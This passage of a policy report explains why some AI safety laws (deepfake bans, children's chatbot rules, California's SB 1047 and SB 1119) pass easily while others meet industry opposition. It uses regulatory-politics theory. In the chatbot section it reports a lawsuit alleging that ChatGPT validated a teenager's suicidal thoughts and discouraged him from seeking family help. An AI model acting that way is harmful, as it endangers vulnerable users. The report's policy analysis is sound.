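# Which AI Safety Rules Meet Organised Opposition and Which Pass Easily

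## How the spread of costs and benefits shapes the politics of a rule

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that aim to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. They include bans on sexual deepfakes, requirements that companies test their most capable models before release, liability for damage that a model causes, and limits on who may buy advanced chips. Legislatures in the United States and Europe have considered many such proposals in recent years. Some bills passed almost without a dissenting vote, while others met well-funded opposition and were vetoed, lost their main provisions in the legislature, or were cut back after becoming law.

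One old explanation for this unevenness is based on who bears a rule's costs and who gains from it, rather than on the rule's merits. The Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson gave it its best-known form in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a volume of studies of nine American regulatory programmes. In Wilson's terms, costs are concentrated when they fall heavily on a few firms or people and diffuse when they fall thinly on many, and benefits are divided the same way. Wilson combined the two distinctions and named each of the four combinations, as DeLong (1982) explained in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book.

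| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Costs concentrated | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| Costs diffuse | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

In client politics a few people gain a lot and everyone else loses a little. The beneficiaries should usually win without much public conflict, because nobody else has much reason to oppose them. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter built on Wilson's scheme, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board. Congress created the board in 1938 to regulate airlines, and for about forty years it ran what amounted to an airline cartel, keeping new companies out and fares up. Passengers paid the higher fares and never organised against the board.

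Interest-group politics involves large stakes on both sides, as in workplace safety, where unions want protection for their members and employers would rather not pay for it. The likely result is a long, visible fight and a settlement that neither side likes much. In majoritarian politics the stakes are small for everyone, so the outcome, if there is one, depends on general opinion. The Princeton chapter tentatively suggests that the creation of Social Security in 1935 came close to this: neither supporters nor opponents of a public pension were well organised, and it passed because of the Depression and huge Democratic majorities.

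The remaining type is entrepreneurial politics, in which a rule burdens a few people heavily and benefits many slightly. Such a proposal would be expected to fail, since the people it burdens will fight it and the people it benefits will barely notice. When one passes, it is usually because an entrepreneur, who may be a legislator, a journalist or a campaigner, has roused the unorganised. Often a focusing event has helped, meaning a sudden accident or scandal that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Many AI safety proposals seem at first sight to be of this type, so a longer example follows.

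### The car safety law of 1966

Safer cars would cost a handful of manufacturers a great deal, while the benefit would be spread across everyone who rode in a car, none of whom could know in advance that a seat belt would save their life. On 29 November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the industry's safety record. Lecker (2021) credits the book with bringing about the federal law of the following year. A rising death rate also helped Nader's case. Regulation's *Twenty Years of Federal Auto Policy* (1985), a history with little sympathy for the law, notes that deaths per mile driven had reached a low in 1961 and then begun to climb, partly because the first baby boomers were now driving, some of them in very fast cars.

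The manufacturers predicted ruin. The Long and Short's *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety* quotes one industry warning about the new standards: "If we can't meet them when they are published we'll have to close down." They did not close down. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 5.50 in 1966 to 3.34 in 1980 and 1.12 in 2015. (The rate had also been falling before 1961, with no federal law in place, so the rules probably account for only part of that.)

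The industry kept resisting after it lost the vote. In 1971 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints (airbags or automatic belts). According to Cook's *The case for (some) regulation, part 2*, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca then went to the Oval Office, where Iacocca, unaware that he was being recorded, told Richard Nixon that "safety has really killed all our business". Between 1974 and 1977 General Motors joined the rest of the industry in defeating the rule, according to a summary by NCJRS, the US Justice Department's research library. Congress had set up the agency in 1966 mainly to write safety rules, but by the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing them, Mashaw and Harfst found in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. It had lost badly in court when companies challenged its rules before they took effect. Judges were much more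 willing to uphold recalls of defective cars, so the agency turned to those instead.

Falling public confidence in business does not easily replace Wilson's scheme as an explanation for the car law, because the fall came after the law passed. The New York Review of Books reported polls in which the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in major companies fell from 58 percent in 1966, the year of the law, to 29 percent in 1972. Congress passed many consumer and environmental laws in that period. A better reason for caution about Wilson's scheme is that he wrote in 1980, when he already knew the consumer laws of the previous fifteen years and would naturally have produced a scheme that fit them.

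### Why small groups with large stakes organise

The types rest on the economist Mancur Olson's claim that a group with a common interest may not act on it, although people used to assume it would. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry that condenses his 1965 book, Olson (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports. A farmer who pays no dues to the farm lobby gets the same higher price as one who does, and a single farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. A sensible farmer therefore keeps the money, and if every farmer does the same, there is no lobby.

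A safety rule can give each firm it burdens far more reason to fight than each person it helps. Suppose a rule would cost five firms $50 million each and bring 100 million people $5 each. Total benefits would be $500 million and total costs $250 million, leaving the country $250 million better off. Someone deciding whether to fight will compare the cost of fighting with *p* × *S*, where *p* is how much the effort changes the chance of winning and *S* is that person's own stake. For one of the firms, a $1 million campaign is worthwhile if it raises the chance of defeating the rule by more than two percentage points, because two percent of $50 million is $1 million. If all five firms split the cost equally, the campaign only has to raise that chance by more than 0.4 points.

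Each citizen has $5 at stake. Even on the generous assumption that one letter to a legislator shifts the odds of the rule passing by one in a million, the letter is worth five ten-thousandths of a cent to its writer, which is less than the price of a stamp. The public could in principle outspend any single firm, since a nickel from each person would raise $5 million, but nobody can collect that money because people who refuse to give would benefit from the rule anyway.

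Olson described two ways a group can get its members to contribute. In a small enough group, each member's contribution visibly matters, and members can bargain with each other about who does what. Each firm in an industry of two equal firms gets half the gain from any lobbying it does, while each member of a group of a million gets a millionth. Large groups need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards only for members who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. Unions have had the closed shop, and doctors' associations have journals, referrals and insurance. Established and well-paid groups tend to have more of these incentives available. Olson observed that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation working mainly for consumers.

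In a small group, the firm with the most at stake may find it worth paying for all the lobbying itself, and its smaller rivals then benefit without contributing. Olson called this "the exploitation of the great by the small". So if only one company's name is on a campaign, that does not mean the others are indifferent.

Costs and benefits alone don't explain which groups organise, because conviction and patrons also matter. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* points out that public-interest groups get most of their money from foundations and wealthy individuals, so they don't need small contributions from everyone who benefits. They have few members and much less money than an industry. When they have influence, it comes from drawing attention to an opinion that most people already hold but seldom think about.

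### When industries want the rule

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that firms seek rules more often than they oppose them. He held that an industry usually acquires its regulation and has it run for its own benefit. The state can help a company in ways no market can, above all by keeping new competitors out. Voters each lose too little to make learning about the regulation worthwhile. Stigler treated rules that hurt the industries they cover, such as the special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as exceptions.

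Stigler's evidence was ingenious but patchy. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (trucks threatened the railways mainly on short ones) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A similar test on occupational licensing gave much weaker results, which Stigler conceded were not robust.

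The theory had an obvious gap, which is that industries do not get everything they want. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, supplied a reason by writing down the politician's problem. The politician wants the largest possible majority *M*, where

*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

Here *N* is the number of voters and *n* is the number who benefit from the policy. The chance that a beneficiary supports the politician is *f*, which rises with the gain per head, and the chance that a loser opposes the politician is *h*, which rises with the loss. Each further dollar moved from losers to winners gains less support and provokes more anger than the one before. The politician therefore stops when the next dollar would lose as much support as it gained, which always happens before the winners have received as much as they could. Peltzman then showed that a politician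 who can treat different losers differently will do so, and may even bring some of them over to the winning side.

The algebra applies whether the winners are producers or the public. When the public gains from a safety rule and a few companies pay for it, the algebra implies that a politician will weaken the rule until another concession to the companies would lose more support than it saved. On that reading, compromise in committee is the normal result, and a total victory for either side would need explaining.

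What Stigler described is usually called regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. It covers rules that are too weak or missing, as well as strict rules that shut out newcomers. In early 2024 they interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Most worried about weak or missing rules, but most did not think American AI policy was already captured. Wilson considered capture far too simple as a general theory and, according to DeLong, thought a single explanation for all regulation would be about as useful as a single explanation for all disease.

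Bruce Yandle added that groups with different motives can form a coalition behind the same rule. While reviewing proposed regulations as a government economist in the late 1970s, he expected industry to complain about the expensive ones and was surprised to meet industry representatives who were afraid of losing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983, draws its explanation from the old laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for those laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers liked the laws because they could sell liquor on Sundays without legal competition. In 1999, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* called the theory "perhaps novel but crude", which seems fair.

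The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory appeals to critics of AI regulation. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance of AI over public rules, casts safety advocates as the Baptists and the large AI companies as potential bootleggers, who could bear the cost of complying with strict rules more easily than a start-up could. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) likewise describes badly designed technology laws as concentrating benefits on incumbents while spreading the costs widely. The argument is coherent, but R Street explains why a company might want strict rules without documenting one that got them. A fairly direct way to check the argument is to look at who lobbies for and against such rules. If strict rules mainly serve the leading companies, those companies should be lobbying for them, or at least keeping quiet, and the complaints should come from smaller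 rivals. If the leading companies pay to defeat a rule, they presumably do not expect to profit from it.

### Regulation as a race

The strength of a young industry changes quickly, although the discussion above treats it as fixed. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) argues that this makes a new technology harder to regulate than an established one, for which the government could impose the right rule before the industry was strong enough to stop it. Nobody yet knows the right rule for a new technology, and the main way to learn it is to let people use the technology and watch what goes wrong. That use also makes the industry grow, so by the time regulators know what to do, the companies may be strong enough to prevent it.

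According to Callander, an economist at Stanford, whether market power becomes political power depends on how many votes lie within the industry and its suppliers, how sympathetic the public is, how much money there is, and whether those votes are in places that matter under the electoral rules. The warning example is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the enormous valuations of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle. Early leaders can also lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach, which gives later firms a reason to imitate them rather than try something different.

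Callander sketches two remedies. Legislators could give an independent agency authority over AI early, while they can still choose the agency and its staff. Or they could shape the industry so that the sources of political power are not concentrated in the same companies, for instance by keeping the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and the most popular products. Companies that compete in the market might then also lobby against each other.

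This is a short theoretical chapter with one worked example, and the 1966 law does not fit its argument well. Carmakers were then among the largest and best-established companies in America, with factories and voters in many states, and they still lost. The race may still be real, but public attention was changing in those years as well as the size of the industry, and Callander says little about that.

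### Objections to the scheme

Classifying a rule by how its costs and benefits are spread assumes that people know what it will cost and whom it will help. The legal scholar Peter Schuck objected early on, as DeLong notes, that very often nobody does. When people do have beliefs about costs, politicians try to change them. The American tax reform of 1986 closed dozens of loopholes, each with determined beneficiaries. Closing the loopholes alone would have been a typical case of entrepreneurial politics, with little chance of success. The reform's designers tied the closures to lower tax rates, which gave them a well-off group of winners to counter the losers. For reasons like these, *Assessing the Lay of the Land* drops Wilson's distinction and sorts proposals by whether each side is organised.

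That repair makes forecasting harder, because we learn who is organised largely by watching who fights, and by then a forecast is of little use. It seems better to keep Wilson's question and answer it early, using the text of the bill to work out who would have to pay, roughly how much, and who would be better off. If the people who then turn up are not the ones we predicted, either somebody has reframed the issue or the theory has failed.

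A single bill can also contain provisions of different types. If it puts testing duties on a few developers and funds university research, the duties are entrepreneurial politics and the funding is client politics. A provision's type can also change over time. Social Security began as something like majoritarian politics, but cutting it today means taking on retired people, who are among the best-organised groups in the country. It therefore makes sense to classify each provision separately, as of a given date. Even then, Dickinson and a safety advocate could disagree about the type of the same testing duty, because one counts protection from competitors as the main benefit and the other counts accidents avoided.

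Trumbull (2012) makes a more basic challenge in *Strength in Numbers*, arguing that the whole tradition descended from Olson misjudges diffuse interests. In Trumbull's view, the hard part of influencing policy is looking legitimate, and organisation matters less. Consumers win when activists, regulators and some part of industry form what Trumbull calls a legitimacy coalition, around a story about protection from harm or wider access to goods. Trumbull cites European farm policy and American drug policy as fields where the weak side won. A follower of Olson could answer that a coalition that includes industry is hardly a victory for the unorganised, and that two fields where weak interests won cannot show how often they win. Both replies have some force. Still, Trumbull's point suggests looking at more than money. A proposal may pass whatever the companies think of it if its story is easy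 to tell and has a victim whom no legislator wants to be seen voting against.

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, emphasises salience, or how much the public notices and cares about an issue. Business has the greatest advantage when salience is low, and that advantage shrinks as salience rises. *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, a Niskanen Center interview with Culpepper and Taeku Lee of Harvard about their book on scandals, reports their finding that corporate scandals can often mobilise the public enough to overcome big business. They add that outrage has a mixed record of producing policy, especially in the United States. Opponents usually respond to outrage by asking for more study and waiting for public attention to move on. Salience fits fairly well into Wilson's scheme, since scandals are one of the things that rescue entrepreneurial proposals. But scandals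 are hard to predict, which makes any forecast that depends on one less reliable.

### Three AI measures, provisionally

A compute-reporting rule requires a developer to tell the government when it trains a model using more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ operations. This compute threshold is a rough proxy for how capable the model is likely to be. The rule affects few companies and benefits the public at large, so its politics are entrepreneurial. But each company has little at stake. If filing a report costs a firm $50,000, a $1 million campaign against the rule would cost more than it could save, so we should expect little more than complaints. Opposition could grow even if the text of the rule stays the same. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that a fixed threshold covers more models as the technology advances,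 eventually including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

Liability rules decide when a developer must pay people whom its model has harmed. A liability shield protects the developer from lawsuits over such harm, often on conditions. Developers have a strong reason to organise because the possible cost to them is large and hard to cap. Future victims cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are, but trial lawyers have long fought business over the right to sue, so liability looks like interest-group politics. A shield with no conditions would be client politics unless trial lawyers organised against it. Ball proposes that developers who accept oversight by certified private bodies be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

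Evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities or whether its safeguards fail. A law can leave them to the developer, assign them to a government body or require an audit by a third party. The burden falls on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, and could be heavy if testing delays a release. Everyone else gains a little safety. This is the clearest entrepreneurial case of the three, so a strict version should need a champion and perhaps an accident. A mild version, in which companies test themselves, should pass more easily. An audit requirement might eventually create its own defenders, because audit firms would depend on it for income. California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024, is the best-known test of these guesses.

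### Four outcomes to watch

Most proposals in most legislatures fail, many of them without visible opponents, so a bill's failure is weak evidence that anyone defeated it. This report therefore records organised opposition separately from passage. A proposal met organised opposition if companies, trade associations or other standing groups spent money or staff time against it. It passed if it became law, with the signature of a governor or president where one is necessary.

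Dilution means removing or weakening a rule's provisions, before or after it passes. It often explains the other results, since dropping one clause can turn an opponent neutral, and a bill may pass because little remains in it to object to. Survival means that the rule is still in force, and enforced, some years later. A law can pass easily and still not survive. In 1988 Congress added catastrophic coverage to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and only one notable pressure group objected. Better-off pensioners then discovered that their premiums would pay for it, and Congress repealed the law.

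## Laws on sexual deepfakes and children's chatbots

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Sexual deepfakes are fabricated sexual images of real people, and laws against them are among the easiest AI rules to pass. The main US federal law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which broadly makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. It covers both real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning images made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

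The Act also gave websites and apps where such images circulate until May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. A platform has 48 hours after receiving a valid request to take the image down, and it must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the image turns out to have been lawful.

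The Senate passed the bill in February 2025 without objection, as the Congressional Record shows, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2. More than 120 organisations supported the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. They include Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok, X, Amazon and Snap, as well as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies.

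Companies that have to remove the images had little reason to resist, because the duty is narrow, it comes with protection from lawsuits, and the prison sentence is for whoever published the image. Those offenders face by far the heaviest burden under the law, and they can hardly form a lobby. The victims, by contrast, were publicly known. Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her school used AI to make sexual images of her. According to the Associated Press, Snapchat refused for nearly a year to remove one, and a visit by Berry and her mother to Senator Ted Cruz inspired the bill. Snapchat's owner later endorsed the bill.

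Ortutay (2025) reported in *Take It Down Act, addressing nonconsensual deepfakes and 'revenge porn,' passes* that critics thought the wording broad enough to lead to censorship, and Privacy Daily (2025) reported objections from encryption advocates in *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns*. The worry about censorship has a basis in the text, because a platform risks enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission if it leaves a doubtful image up, but faces no liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, many platforms will presumably remove images before checking them, and people could exploit this to get lawful pictures taken down. Those who would lose lawful posts are scattered and do not yet know they will be affected, so advocacy groups had to argue for them. This was organised opposition, but it persuaded at most two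 members of the House.

Weak opposition did not guarantee passage. The Senate had also passed the bill unanimously in the previous Congress, but it died because House leaders never held a vote on it, according to Deseret News (2025). By the next Congress, Melania Trump had made the bill a personal cause and the president was pushing for it, while the groups it would burden and benefit were largely the same.

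The states had acted sooner, and by April 2025, 30 of them had laws that explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. In 2025 state legislatures enacted 68 of the 301 deepfake bills before them, most of them on sexual images, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*, which calls the subject an easy target. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, a study based on a tracker of state AI bills, adds that legislators already knew how to write such a law. They could take an existing statute on harassment or revenge pornography, define the new act and attach a penalty, without creating a new regulator.

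Deepfake laws may become harder to pass. California's AB 621 makes companies liable if they keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after someone has notified them. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, expects the next bills to cover payment processors, cloud providers and the makers of image generators. Those companies can organise, and liability for other people's images gives them a reason to oppose the bills.

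### Chatbot laws in states run by both parties

California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. The definition covers both products sold as virtual friends, such as Replika, and general assistants such as ChatGPT.

California and New York passed the first companion-chatbot laws in 2025. California's SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, requires companies to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. Under the 2025 text, a company also had to tell users it knew were minors that they were talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. According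 to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), early versions of SB 243 also required a third-party audit, which legislators removed after industry objected.

In the first half of 2026, state legislators introduced more than 100 such bills and enacted 14, as Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted. Democrats controlled six of the states and Republicans eight. Most of the laws build on the two from 2025, requiring a warning that the chatbot is not human and measures against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Oregon's also lets individuals sue. (Engine calls it the first to do so, but SB 243 already did.)

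Babwah Brennen found that bills with Republican support are more likely to require strong age verification and parental oversight. The parties differ in degree, since Democratic-run California and New York also adopted age checks later in 2026. California's law relies mainly on an age bracket that parents set on a child's device, which passes it on to apps. A company that prefers not to check can treat every user as a child.

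In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, but the order listed child safety among the subjects that states should remain free to regulate. Babwah Brennen thinks this exception may have steered legislators towards chatbots, but also that the subject would probably have drawn attention anyway.

With chatbots, unlike deepfakes, no third party stands between the product and the harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. The Assembly analysis lists other cases involving ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. The basic chatbot bills still passed, so legislators apparently did not need a third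 party to blame. If they had gone easy on technology companies only because they could blame someone else, the chatbot bills should have met much more resistance than the deepfake bills.

Cost is a better explanation, since notices, reminders and crisis-line referrals are cheap to add to software. Lawsuits had also pushed companies to adopt safeguards before any law required them. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents when the system detects that a teenager is in acute distress. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18. A rule that requires what a company already does costs that company little and makes its competitors do the same.

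### The provisions that companies fought

AB 1064, a 2025 California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have placed heavier demands on companies than SB 243. It would have barred them from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexual conversations with a child. Showing that a large language model is not capable of something is difficult, so a cautious company might have had to exclude minors entirely. Lobbyists for OpenAI and the major technology groups opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, warning that it might keep minors off companion chatbots altogether. Both bills responded to the same deaths in the same year, so sympathy for the victims cannot explain why only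 one became law.

After the veto, Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that was the main sponsor of AB 1064, prepared a ballot measure, and OpenAI prepared a competing one. In January 2026 they merged the two into a joint measure that Common Sense Media (2026) described as the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the nation. Other child-safety groups published an open letter against OpenAI writing its own regulations, and the group Children Now said that the measure "contained numerous loopholes". Common Sense Media and OpenAI then halted the measure, and the dispute returned to the legislature.

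Padilla's SB 1119 built on the framework of the halted measure, which had also included risk assessments and audits. SB 1119 required both every year and gave children and parents a right to sue. In April an industry coalition sent legislators the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), which objected more to the bill's wording than to its existence. The coalition opposed the bill "unless amended" but called it a step in the right direction. It also praised the legislature as a place where everyone affected could negotiate, in contrast to ballot measures.

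The coalition called the audits expensive and ineffective and the risk assessments too prescriptive, and it wanted narrower liability. TechNet, which had supported the federal deepfake law, complained about the return of the audit that legislators had removed from SB 243. A group representing startups argued that audits would burden small firms most. Legislators then changed most of the disputed provisions, as shown by comparing the June text with the final one, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

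| Provision | June 2026 | As signed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before release of a new or substantially modified chatbot; one assessment can cover similar products |
| Outside audit | Every year, once the attorney general has written rules | First by 2029, then normally every two years; firms with revenue under $500 million exempt until 2032 |
| Audit report | Goes to the attorney general | A summary goes to the attorney general, who can obtain the full report only for cause |
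| Suits by children and parents | For any violation that causes actual harm; punitive damages available | For breaches of certain duties only; emotional harm must be serious and financial harm above $1,000; punitive damages no longer listed |
| Civil penalties | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | The same |

The companies did not get everything they wanted. Conversations with a child still stop by default after one hour and are limited to two hours a day, although TechNet had objected to both rules. The penalties also survived, and a negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a company as much as $500 million. Some restrictions on the chatbots became tighter. The final law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional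 support. Child-safety groups had asked for rules of this kind. The concessions to industry mostly concern who may inspect or sue a company, rather than what a chatbot may say to a child. The politician in Peltzman's model would make roughly the same concessions, since few voters follow the timing of audits but almost all have a view about romantic chatbots for children.

The amendment narrowing the right to sue came on the Friday before the final vote. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety Bill Passed* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to the governor about the bill that same week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had any part in the amendment. The company published its endorsement shortly before the legislature passed the bill on 31 August. Less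 than two weeks earlier, it had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with safeguards and parental controls, so it was already doing some of what the law would require.

OpenAI's record suggests that it wanted to keep its teenage users, since it opposed a rule that might have made it lose them and accepted one that let them stay. This explanation is simpler than seeing OpenAI as a bootlegger that endorsed a rule to burden its smaller rivals. The bootlegger view is also hard to maintain, at least until 2032, because the revenue exemption spares smaller companies the audit but not OpenAI.

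The final Senate vote on SB 1119 was 39 to 0, the same as the first in the spring. The votes alone suggest that nobody objected to the bill at any stage. Newsom signed it on 10 September under the name "Adam's Law", after Adam Raine. Another of Padilla's chatbot bills, SB 300, had passed the Senate 38 to 0 and was before the Assembly's appropriations committee in July.

A New York law complicates the argument from cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B in October 2026, a year after the veto of California's expensive AB 1064, and the California analysis describes it as building on that bill's language. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, the law bans 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, and requires companies to use several methods of checking age. The attorney general can seek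 penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

Public opinion may have shifted in that year, as more families sued and more cases reached the newspapers. Hochul herself cited "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). Newsom seems to have changed his position too. A year earlier, he had vetoed a bill because it risked shutting minors out. On the day he signed SB 1119, he also signed a law requiring social media companies either to remove features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected that the law amounted to a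 ban. New York may also have written a rule that is easier to comply with, since a company can remove a listed feature more easily than it can prove what a model will never do.

Congress has been slower on chatbots than on deepfakes. In early 2026 the bipartisan SAFE BOTs Act was before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*. The bill would make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, which is less than many states already require. In July, Babwah Brennen still described a federal law on children's online safety as a possibility, and wrote that it might override the stricter state laws.

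## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the transparency laws that followed

On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable AI models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which covers the same models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both bills, and both address the danger that a model might help someone kill many people or might itself do damage on that scale. No such disaster had happened, so Wiener had no victims to point to, unlike the legislators who wrote the chatbot bills. Because the author, state and governor stayed the same while the duties changed a great deal, the two bills offer a rough experiment on how much a rule's cost matters, although other things also changed during that year.

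### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) placed duties on anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and on anyone who spent more than $10 million on large-scale fine-tuning (further training on new data) of such a model. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the covered models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

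SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

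SB 1047 would have required developers, before releasing a covered model, to test it, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. They could not have released a model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year, and they would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify customers buying enough of it to train a covered model.

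The attorney general could sue over violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap them. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its protocol and how that protocol compared with those of similar developers.

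These duties are entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's sense. The bill also had two provisions of a different kind, which protected employees who reported dangers and set out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) observed that Google, Meta and Microsoft concentrated on testing and liability in their long letters to legislators and said little about the whistleblower rules.

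### How the opposition grew

SB 1047 passed every vote in the legislature, but by shrinking margins. No senator voted against it in committee, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which reproduces the official record. An Assembly committee passed it 11 to 3 in August. The full Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 the next day. The Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

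Votes against the bill increased even though the August text was milder than the May text in most respects. Opponents had spent the summer organising. Party also mattered, as KQED reported that the August committee vote had followed party lines. The Senate vote in May made the bill's chances look much better than they were.

Most of the companies that expected to be covered by SB 1047 opposed it. Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and Microsoft also wrote against it. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Meta's deputy chief privacy officer complained of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

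OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill for a different reason, arguing that weapons and national security are matters for the federal government, which has the experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It supported three bills in Congress that it said would back the new US AI Safety Institute, give researchers access to computing, and fund education about AI; none of these measures would require OpenAI to test a model.

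In July Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, told legislators that it did not support the bill but would if they made a list of changes. They made many of these changes, and on 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models of a similar size, said publicly that California should probably pass the bill.

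The cost of testing alone cannot explain why the others objected. Google and OpenAI already had policies much like the protocol in the bill, and Wiener repeatedly said he was only asking companies to run the tests they had promised. Anthropic had applied its own policy to two product launches and called it a reasonable burden for a company that could afford a $100 million model. The bill would have added legal force, with outsiders checking the work and possibly very large damages if it proved inadequate. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech". That explanation fits, though Gandhi was not neutral, since Encode Justice, a youth group, cosponsored the bill.

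Four of the largest AI companies opposed SB 1047, and the developer most sympathetic to the bill spent the summer trying to make it less strict. This does not fit the theory that large AI companies want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals.

### Opponents whom the bill did not cover

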